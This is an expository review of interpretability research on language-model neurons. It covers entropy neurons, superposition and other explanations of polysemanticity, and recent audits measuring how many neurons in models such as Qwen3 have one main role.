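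Before computing the next-token scores, the model rescales the final residual stream vector to a standard length. A few directions in this vector have almost no direct effect on the scores, and an entropy neuron writes almost entirely along those directions. This makes the vector longer, so rescaling shrinks everything else in it, including the parts that determine the scores.

Suppose the part that matters has length 3 and the neuron adds 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so after rescaling every score is 3/5 of what it would have been. For three possible tokens, the result might be:

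| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the neuron | 5 | 3 | 0 | |
| Probability | 87.6% | 11.9% | 0.6% | 0.58 bits |
| Score with the neuron | 3 | 1.8 | 0 | |
| Probability | 74.0% | 22.3% | 3.7% | 0.98 bits |

Token A is still the most likely, but the model is less confident in it.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, first letting the rescaling change as usual and then holding it fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference to the effect on the model's predictions for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, the largest being LLaMA2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium by removing the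 nonlinear part of the rescaling, after which the model's entropy neurons no longer had any effect.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small activates when the model continues repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising during the repetition, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but makes confident errors less severe.

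They also found token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One of them, in Pythia 410M, brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur.

Measures based on topics misclassify such neurons. An entropy neuron that responds to repetition can fire in song lyrics, contracts and code, so its context entropy is high. It has a single function, but grouping its top-activating texts by subject would suggest several unrelated meanings, and the tokens it promotes would suggest none. If contracts contain more repetition than the other texts, the neuron could also appear to specialise in law.

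Position neurons can be misleading in a similar way. Voita and colleagues found some in the OPT models that fire only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever it is about. Suppose such a neuron fires on the first 10 tokens of every document. If chat messages are 50 tokens long and legal documents are 2,000, it fires on 20% of chat tokens and 0.5% of legal tokens. Comparing these rates makes about 98% of its activity appear to be in chat and gives a context entropy of only 0.17 bits out of a possible 1.

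Confidence neurons are probably a small group, and they don't explain every change in a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, although that training changes the model's confidence.

### Depth and scale in newer models

Most of the early surveys used models of at most 7 billion parameters, although Voita and colleagues went up to 66 billion. The models were mostly trained on English, and only the LLaMA and Gemma models that Stolfo and colleagues included had gated neurons rather than plain ones. In later studies, a neuron's role also depends on its depth, but the specialised neurons are not always in the middle layers.

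The depth at which specialised neurons appear seems to vary with the concept. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that the language-specific neurons found by entropy in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B are mostly in the early and late layers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) searched Llama 3 for neurons that respond to personality traits and found most of them around layers 6–11 and 16–19. That study took the 1,000 most selective neurons for each trait, so it shows where the best candidates are but not how many neurons specialise.

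Studies agree more about what neurons do to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze compared the reading and output vectors of neurons in 12 gated models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to add more of a direction they detect, while in the late layers they tend to remove it. This resembles the shift in GPT-2 from promoting tokens to suppressing them. A neuron can do either and still be polysemantic.

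*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest new evidence on scale. It compares models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart by correlation. The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%.

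This partly answers a question from the GPT-2 work, where the larger model had a lower share of universal neurons. But it also had fewer of them, 1,253 compared with about 1,530 in GPT2-small. The two studies use different rules. Dravid and colleagues require no minimum correlation, so their matches may include weak ones, although untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend.

The matched neurons also became more selective as the models grew, judging by the kurtosis of their token scores. Kurtosis is high when a neuron strongly favours or suppresses a few tokens, whether or not those tokens are related. In larger models, the texts that most activated the matched neurons also included more code and mathematics. The other neurons showed neither change.

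Dravid and colleagues ran a stronger test on one matched neuron, using its activations to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. It reached an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also fires on JavaScript reached 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 from choosing at random. The matched neuron clearly specialises in JavaScript among programming languages, though the test doesn't show whether it also responds to something outside code.

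### Why a search cannot give the share

All these surveys found specialised neurons, but a search for chosen features can't show how common such neurons are. If each of 100 features had ten dedicated neurons in the largest Pythia model, that would be 1,000 neurons, or 0.2% of the total. The other 99.8% might respond to single concepts outside the list or to mixtures of unrelated concepts, and the probes would give the same results either way.

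Surveys of recurring neurons cover the whole model, but the share of neurons that recur can be higher or lower than the share that specialise. Estimating the share that specialise requires testing a random sample of neurons, whatever they respond to. The 2026 audits of whole models attempt something closer to this.

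## Why one neuron comes to serve several concepts

Researchers disagree about why polysemantic neurons exist, and the answer affects how much we can learn by studying neurons one at a time. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so unrelated concepts have to share them. If so, the set of concepts that activate a neuron is close to arbitrary. But a neuron can also become polysemantic by accident at the start of training, because the network's concepts don't line up with single neurons, or because the neuron first responds to one concept and gradually comes to respond to related ones. Different explanations can be true of different neurons.

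### How rare concepts can share neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the model needs six concepts. With one neuron per concept, two concepts would have none. Instead, each concept can have its own pair of neurons:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opera | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
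| Glaciers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Violence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron now serves three unrelated concepts, but a later neuron can still detect chess. It adds the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. If only chess is present, the result is 1. The same calculation for each of the other five concepts gives 0, so the model can identify any concept that appears alone without error.

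The code fails when two concepts occur together. Chess and violence together activate all four neurons equally, as do taxes and glaciers, or opera and rice, so all six detectors give 1 in each case. Chess and taxes together set the activations to 2, 1, 1 and 0. The detectors for chess and taxes then respond at double strength, and those for opera and rice respond falsely.

Sharing a neuron is therefore worthwhile only if its concepts rarely occur together. If each concept is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.15% of cases, compared with about 58% if each is present 30% of the time.

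Two concepts share fewer neurons, on average, in a larger layer. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and each concept uses ten of them at random, two concepts share only 0.1 neurons on average. But each neuron also serves more concepts as the number of concepts grows. With 10,000 concepts that are each present 1% of the time, about 100 would be present at once, and each neuron would be responding to one of them on average.

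### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this kind of sharing. They trained small networks to compress n numbers, each standing for the strength of one concept, into m numbers and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the n original strengths, h is the compressed version, and x′ is the reconstruction. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents concept i. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises

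L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

summed over concepts and examples, where I_i is the importance of concept i.

The simplest case has two equally important concepts and one dimension. The network can give the whole dimension to one concept and always guess the average for the other. Or it can represent them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the second concept is present, h is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets the reconstruction of the first to zero. Both reconstructions are then perfect unless the two concepts coincide. If p = 1 − S is the chance that a concept is present, the average errors are p/3 − p²/4 for the dedicated dimension and p²/3 for the shared one:

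| Each concept present | Error, dedicated dimension | Error, shared dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 30% | 0.078 | 0.030 |
| 57% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Importance matters because representing a second concept on the same neuron adds errors to the first. If the first concept has importance 1 and the second has importance I, sharing is better when I exceeds 2p / (4 − 5p), where p is the fraction of the time each concept is present. The second concept need only be about 0.5% as important as the first if each is present 1% of the time, but more than 24% as important if each is present 30% of the time.

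The trained networks behaved in much the same way. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 20 concepts in five dimensions, with each concept 0.7 times as important as the one before. A network without the ReLU always represented only the five most important concepts. The network with the ReLU did the same when every concept was always present. As the concepts became rarer, it represented more than five, at first by arranging the less important ones in opposite pairs.

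With five concepts, two dimensions and high sparsity, the directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, a concept with strength 1 gives its two neighbours a value of 0.31 and the other two concepts a value of −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values and a bias of −0.31 cancels the positive ones, but the bias also lowers the estimate of the concept that is present.

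The compressed vector h in this model resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on it. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, including some that had to output the absolute value of each input. Two neurons dedicated to each input are enough for this task, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the inputs were rarely zero, each neuron served a single input. As the inputs became sparser, some neurons started to serve several inputs, and eventually all of them did.

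These results show that superposition can occur among neurons and can be useful for computation as well as storage. They don't show how common it is in language models, because the researchers chose the number of concepts, made most of them independent, and rewarded the networks for recovering every one. A language model with too few neurons can also leave out a distinction, such as the one between two makes of car, instead of representing it in superposition.

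### Accidents at the start of training

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that mixed neurons can arise even when a network has more than enough neurons for all its concepts. A network's weights are random before training, so each concept activates some neurons slightly more than others. Training can strengthen this difference until the concept depends on a single neuron, for example if it penalises spreading activity over many neurons. If two concepts initially activate the same neuron most strongly, that neuron can end up serving both.

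Concepts might share a neuron by chance. If n concepts are each assigned to one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1) / 2m. With 512 concepts and 1,024 neurons, that is about 128 pairs, even though there are two neurons for every concept. Reducing the expected number to one pair would take about 131,000 neurons. Training may separate some of these pairs, so the calculation roughly indicates the number of opportunities for mixing, not the number of mixed neurons.

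Training on the same problem can also produce either polysemantic or monosemantic neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly compressed 512 artificial concepts, an average of eight present at a time, into 64 input numbers and trained networks to recover the strength of each concept. The hidden layer had 1,024 neurons, enough for one per concept, so the concepts were in superposition in the input but did not have to be among the neurons.

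They measured how specialised each neuron was by activating one concept at a time at full strength:

r = (activation on the neuron's strongest concept) / (sum of its positive activations on all concepts)

A neuron that reaches 1 on one concept, 0.25 on another and 0 on the rest has r = 0.8. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic only if r exceeded 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the learning rate scales each adjustment during training) reached the same error with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 concepts had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to most of the concepts. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how the highly polysemantic networks solved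 the task.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron silent unless its input is large, so it can ignore weak interference from other concepts. Starting all the biases near −1 led to mostly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested. (Neurons with such low biases never fire at first, so Jermyn and colleagues also had to shrink the biases gradually until training could begin.)

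On the task of calculating the absolute difference between two sets of concepts, the networks with more monosemantic neurons had lower error. In the original task, where some concepts were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the error had stopped falling noticeably. The networks were still learning rare concepts that had little effect on the total error, so more neurons may still become monosemantic after a network's error has levelled off.

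Jermyn and colleagues found that even their most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, the same as the number of inputs. These neurons mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output. They responded to many concepts but served one general function, as entropy neurons do in language models.

A neuron can therefore mix concepts even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. These experiments provide less evidence about networks that have too few. Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic, and the clean solutions described here had about twice as many neurons as concepts. Mixing also became harder to avoid once a typical example contained as many concepts as there were input numbers. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents, so it is unclear which of these conditions it meets.

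### Concepts that don't line up with neurons

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can also respond to several concepts without superposition. This can happen when a network has no more concepts than neurons, or when it does not represent concepts linearly.

Even when there are no more concepts than neurons, a neuron can respond to several concepts because their directions may be at an angle to the neuron axes, as in the earlier example with the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). Rotating these by 45 degrees would give each concept its own axis. Superposition is much harder to undo, because there are more concepts than axes and no rotation can give every concept its own. The nonlinear function in each neuron favors representing concepts in single neurons, but doesn't force the network to do so.

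The network might also use a nonlinear code. Three neurons that are each either on or off have eight possible patterns, enough for the seven days of the week:

| Day | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | off | off | on |
| Tuesday | off | on | off |
| Wednesday | off | on | on |
| Thursday | on | off | off |
| Friday | on | off | on |
| Saturday | on | on | off |
| Sunday | on | on | on |

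Each neuron is on for four days, and no neuron represents any particular day. Adding the patterns for Monday and Tuesday gives the pattern for Wednesday, so the sum of two days' patterns can't be used to represent both days. A sparse autoencoder would be a poor tool for finding this code because it rewrites activations as sums. It could list all seven patterns as separate features, but it would not show how the neurons are organised.

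Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives evidence that language models can process directions in their activations nonlinearly. He trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These vectors are not individual neurons, and Hewitt trained them to have these effects, so the experiments show that a model can respond to a direction in a strongly nonlinear way, but not that it normally stores concepts like this.

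If it does, some neurons that look polysemantic would be part of a systematic code, but describing them one by one would miss it.

### Growth into related concepts

Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one concept, extends to a related one, and then extends to something related to that. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the two were unrelated.

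In Cammarata's explanation, unlike in superposition, each concept is connected to one that the neuron already served. The neuron may still be polysemantic by the usual input definition, but a researcher could understand it by following the connections. Under superposition, two concepts share a neuron because they rarely interfere, so a researcher who knows one can infer little about the other.

Cammarata's case rests partly on InceptionV1, a 2014 image model that supplied the best-known examples of polysemanticity. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Gao (2026) describes Cammarata's current interpretation of this neuron in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone. On this reading, the neuron's positive pole responds to V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat.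 Its negative pole responds to round shapes, such as balls, wheels and round faces.

Researchers had often studied such neurons by generating an artificial image that activated them as strongly as possible. According to Gao, cats and dogs are so common in the training images that traces of fur and whiskers can appear in the generated images even when the neuron responds to something else. Cammarata's team constrained the process to stay close to how real images activate the neuron, and looked at both poles instead of only the positive one.

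The flames and the fireboat are the most persuasive evidence for this reinterpretation, because nothing about cats or cars would predict them. Changing only the shape would test it further. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a plain drawing of a V and much less to a cat with flattened ears and rounded features. If it still responds to the round-faced cat, the V shape is at most part of the explanation.

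The other example is the circuit that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used to introduce superposition in *Zoom In* (2020). A neuron that detects cars appeared to feed into several dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Gao explains that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, whether they are dogs or cars. Their signals then pass to separate circuits for recognising dogs and cars. If so, the neurons respond to both because dogs and cars share a visual property.

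Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, leaving its size and training data unchanged. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99–100% of the neurons in the improved version's last layer easily interpretable. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, like the single car neuron mentioned earlier, rather than neurons that each responded to several unrelated things.

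This is good evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons made InceptionV1's last layer hard to interpret, because the improved network had no more capacity and was trained on the same images. It also fits the finding by Jermyn and colleagues that networks can do the same task with very different numbers of neurons that each represent one concept. But "easily interpretable" was Cammarata's judgement, made with better tools than researchers had in 2019. To separate the effect of the tools from that of the architecture, someone would have to rate neurons from both networks with the same tools, without knowing which network each neuron came from.

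He also retrained the original architecture, and its late layers were still messy. When he followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, they were growing into reasonable, nearby concepts. A connection that someone finds afterwards is weaker evidence, because a long enough chain can connect almost anything. Gao describes a neuron that might start by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers, extend to other yellow objects and to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually respond to broccoli. Each step is plausible, but many other steps would have been plausible too.

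The evidence from image models also doesn't settle the question for language models. Cammarata estimates in an essay that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one large language model have one main job, but critics such as Chris Potts of Stanford University regard the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

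### Superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the feed-forward neurons. She limits her claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity. A model with spare capacity does not need to compress anything, so finding neurons in it that each represent a single concept would reveal little about superposition.

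She gives four reasons. First, the residual stream needs compression much more. Second, superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Third, extra machinery to correct the resulting errors is probably not worthwhile. Fourth, VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting a model's weights into subcomponents, found fewer active subcomponents in the feed-forward blocks than there are neurons.

Llama-3.1-8B illustrates the difference in need. Across all its layers, 112 neurons write to the residual stream for each of the stream's dimensions. If even a small fraction of those neurons contributed distinct concepts, the stream would have to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A single layer, in contrast, has 3.5 neurons for each dimension it reads from.

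The argument about noise is plausible for a similar reason. A neuron that reads from a crowded residual stream picks up some interference from unrelated concepts. If it has a negative bias and serves one concept, it can stay inactive when the interference is weak. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues worked this way. Their inputs were in superposition, and in the clean solutions each concept had its own neuron. If the neurons were in superposition too, some would fire for other concepts and add new errors to the stream, and later layers would have to handle both sources of noise.

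Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but this doesn't require superposition among the neurons. A layer with 100 neurons for people and 100 for sports can represent 10,000 person-sport pairs, even though each neuron serves a single concept. Storing which of those pairs are true may take more neurons, so the example shows only that a model doesn't need one neuron per fact.

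The count of subcomponents is also limited evidence. An accurate count would suggest that a feed-forward block performs no more distinct computations than it has neurons, but those neurons could still be polysemantic, because even a small number of computations can overlap on the same neurons. The count would be too low if the method missed some subcomponents.

Other researchers accept superposition in both the neurons and the residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes neurons as polysemantic and studies what happens after they are replaced with cleaner units. Even perfectly clean units have to pass information through the residual stream, where their directions overlap, and this creates apparent connections between unrelated units. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections went unused across millions of tokens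 because the two units were never active together. If Linsefors is right about neurons, researchers can skip the replacement step, but they still have to work out which connections between neurons are real.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about which concepts share a neuron and what happens when someone retrains the model:

| Explanation | Concepts that share a neuron | After retraining from new random weights | With more neurons |
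|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Unrelated, and rarely present together | Mostly different combinations | Less sharing |
| Accident at the start | Unrelated | Different combinations | Fewer accidents, but some remain |
| Concepts at an angle | Any | Possibly a different angle | Mixing may remain |
| Growth | Each related to another that the neuron serves | Similar connections | Neurons for narrower concepts |

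*Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, offers some evidence on retraining. It found that pairs of unrelated sparse autoencoder features that interfere in one language model also tend to interfere in others, which counts against the idea that models pack features together arbitrarily.

How often a neuron's concepts occur together can also help distinguish superposition from growth. Under superposition, concepts that share a neuron interfere least if they never occur together, so they should appear together no more often than chance. Growth would often connect concepts that do appear together, such as dogs and fields of flowers, but it can also connect alternatives like "diy" and "do it yourself", which a writer rarely uses in the same place. Frequent co-occurrence would therefore be hard to explain by superposition, while infrequent co-occurrence doesn't rule out growth.

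Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't rule out superposition, which also predicts that a neuron's concepts rarely occur together. A more informative test would collect everything the neuron contributes across many texts and check whether those contributions are related.

The order in which a neuron acquires its concepts would best distinguish growth from superposition. A researcher could save copies of a language model throughout training, choose neurons at random, and record when each starts to respond to a new concept. Raters would then see what a neuron responded to before and guess which of two concepts it acquired next. One would be the correct answer, and the other would be a concept that another neuron in the same layer acquired at about the same time. Raters should be right much more than half the time if neurons grow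 into related concepts, but only about half the time if the packing is arbitrary. Because they choose before they know the answer, they can't invent a connection afterwards.

If a neuron came to serve two concepts by chance at initialization, it would have a slight preference for both before training, and both responses would strengthen from there. Comparing models of several widths would help to distinguish this from superposition, since such accidents should still occur in layers that have far more neurons than they need.

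## Judging a neuron by its role in the computation

The texts that activate a neuron don't show what the model does with those activations. Some activations may be too weak to affect any prediction, and activations on texts that look unrelated may have the same effect. Researchers can instead study how the rest of the network uses the neuron. In October and November 2026, a group at Goodfire used this approach to argue that most neurons in large language models can be understood one at a time. Other researchers doubt that the results hold for other models, or that they help much in explaining what a model does.

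The most detailed evidence comes from Tigges and colleagues, who studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token. They considered three ways neurons could have turned out to be the wrong units to study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role. Neurons might activate strongly on inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when, and how strongly, the neurons fire.

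### How many activations the model needs

For each token, the router picks experts that together have 4,096 neurons in a layer. Tigges and colleagues first kept only the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If the error were normally 2 nats per token, it would rise by 0.058 nats, and the probability the model gives the correct token would typically fall by about 6%.

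The strongest 320 neurons differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. When Zhou and colleagues permanently removed only a quarter of the neurons from six mixture-of-experts models, the models kept 91–98% of their original performance on average.

Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their influence on later parts of the network when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it, so they concentrate on strong activations when studying a neuron's role.

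### What weak activations contribute

Weak activations could still matter if there are enough of them. Suppose each of the 320 strong activations adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, and each of the 3,776 weak ones adds a vector of length 0.1. If all these vectors are at right angles, the sum of the strong ones has length 17.9 and the sum of the weak ones has length 6.1. But if the weak ones all point the same way, their sum has length 378. Setting all the weak activations to zero at once is a good test of their combined effect, and the small rise in error suggests that this effect is small on average.

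However, the average can hide large effects on a few tokens. If a rise of 0.058 nats came entirely from 1% of the tokens, the error on those tokens would rise by 5.8 nats, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. Reasoning may be affected in this way. Tigges and colleagues describe using "double-negative" activations to restore reasoning, presumably those whose gate and input factors are both negative. These are usually small because Swish never falls below −0.28, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations would discard most of them. In the "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the activations with two negative factors had the clearest meaning.

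On the other hand, setting a neuron's activations to zero can exaggerate how much information they carry. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons that strongly affected its choice. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also made almost no difference.

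The 12 neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. The activations were typically 2.53 in size and differed by only 0.12 from the neuron's average on other questions. The model needed this constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about the particular question. Part of the 2.9% rise in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may also come from losing a constant signal. Replacing each weak activation with the neuron's average instead of zero would show how large that part is.

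### Modes

To find out what a neuron does when it fires strongly, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive the activation and how later neurons use it. They call these connections a subcircuit. They then group similar subcircuits into modes, so that each mode corresponds to one role. Here is an invented neuron with two modes:

| Where it fires | What drives it | What its output is used for | Mode |
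|---|---|---|---|
| After an opening bracket in a contract | Neurons that detect "(" | Predicting ")" | 1 |
| After an opening bracket in computer code | Neurons that detect "(" | Predicting ")" | 1 |
| On "Monday" in a diary | Neurons that detect weekdays | Predicting "morning" | 2 |

Grouping the texts by subject would suggest that the neuron has three meanings. Grouping them by subcircuit leaves two, because it correctly combines the two uses of brackets and still separates brackets from weekdays.

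Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. The others had a small number of identifiable modes. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "Tornado". The usual definition, based on inputs, makes this neuron polysemantic because a state and a storm are unrelated, but judged by its role in the computation, it has one main function and a rare second one. Both words end in "ado", which may be why they share a neuron.

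The dominant mode can depend on the corpus. Suppose that in general web text the neuron fires 990 times for Colorado and 10 times for "Tornado", with the same effect each time. Colorado then accounts for 99% of its effect. In a collection of storm reports from Oklahoma, the neuron might fire 5 times for Colorado and 500 times for "Tornado", which would make "Tornado" the dominant mode.

A low number of modes is evidence about neurons only if other directions in the same layer have more. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its individual dimensions, so Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline. A random direction combines many neurons, so if individual neurons are the natural units, its strong activations should involve a wider mixture of subcircuits. If random directions had equally few modes, the low number for neurons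 might come from the clustering method or the choice of texts.

### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. They then tested whether a language model could use the description in three ways:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Say whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Predict its activation on each token where it fires strongly | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablation |
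| Write text that activates it | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% accuracy is limited evidence that a description is right, because random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron fires only on Colorado but its description is "US states", the judge makes a mistake only when a random passage mentions another state. A judge that is 95% accurate on both activating and non-activating passages could also be wrong about most of the passages it picks from ordinary text. If the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, only about 2% of the picked passages would activate it. A harder test would use passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron.

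The second test replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much of the damage from ablation this repairs. One can write the score as

recovered = (L_ablated − L_simulated) / (L_ablated − L_best)

where each L is a prediction error, and L_best is the lowest error that the replacement could achieve. Suppose the error is 2.00 normally, 2.10 after ablation, and 2.02 at best. A score of 73% then corresponds to an error of about 2.04, which repairs 58% of the total damage. Bills and colleagues had found a similar test too expensive to run on every neuron. The 73% applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

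The texts a model wrote from the descriptions are perhaps the most persuasive result. A description probably could not help a model write text that activates a neuron more strongly than every passage in 10 billion tokens unless it captured something that drives the neuron. But a text about Colorado could do this even if the description left out the "Tornado" mode, and leaving out a rare mode would hardly affect the other two tests. The tests therefore give better evidence that a description is right about a neuron's main role than that the neuron has no other role.

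### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata, who is also one of the authors of the November study, had published estimates for Qwen3-32B, a dense model, in October. He called the audits preliminary and gave these figures for neuron poles:

| What the pole does | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

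He contrasts this with two results from 2023. In GPT-2 XL, 1.7% of neurons had good descriptions, and neurons in Anthropic's one-layer model had a median rating of 0 out of 14. Those studies used different models, tools and criteria, and they counted whole neurons rather than poles. If 90% of poles have one main role, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main role on each pole, though the two roles may be unrelated.

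The categories also don't include a pole with two clear but unrelated functions. Either Cammarata found hardly any such poles, or they are among the ones he doesn't yet understand. Tigges and colleagues do describe some neurons in their model as genuinely polysemantic.

Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated, the neuron's depth, how densely its subcircuits are packed, and what counts as one thing. Including weak activations mostly adds related things; a neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a looser standard than having one job, since a neuron with two related jobs would also meet it.

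He also notes that researchers can define a strong activation by its percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's maximum. The choice matters most for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, the top 3% of its activations include about 300 tokens for every one it fires on, so nearly all of them are close to zero and someone reading a sample would see no pattern. A cut-off at half the maximum would leave only tokens on which the neuron fires.

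Cammarata included an overall figure because early readers felt lost without one, and he regards it as a rough guide. It is a useful estimate of how many poles he could make sense of, but it doesn't measure how often another researcher would agree with him. Measuring that would require several people to rate the same randomly chosen poles independently.

### The same test on 23 models

Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of removing weak activations in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the research group inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models, 17 dense and 6 mixture-of-experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group allowed prediction error to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

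Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was much higher. The number rose in all four dense families:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
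| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number of neurons needed per layer rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The rule is also stricter for larger models because they usually start with lower errors. A 2.9% rise is 0.10 nats for a model with an error of 3.5 nats, but 0.058 nats for one with an error of 2 nats. Ranking neurons by activation alone also ignores the lengths of their output vectors, so a model might need fewer neurons under a better ranking.

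Even so, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one prediction. This is a serious problem for explaining everything a model does, but much less of one for explaining a single behaviour, which may depend on only a few of those neurons.

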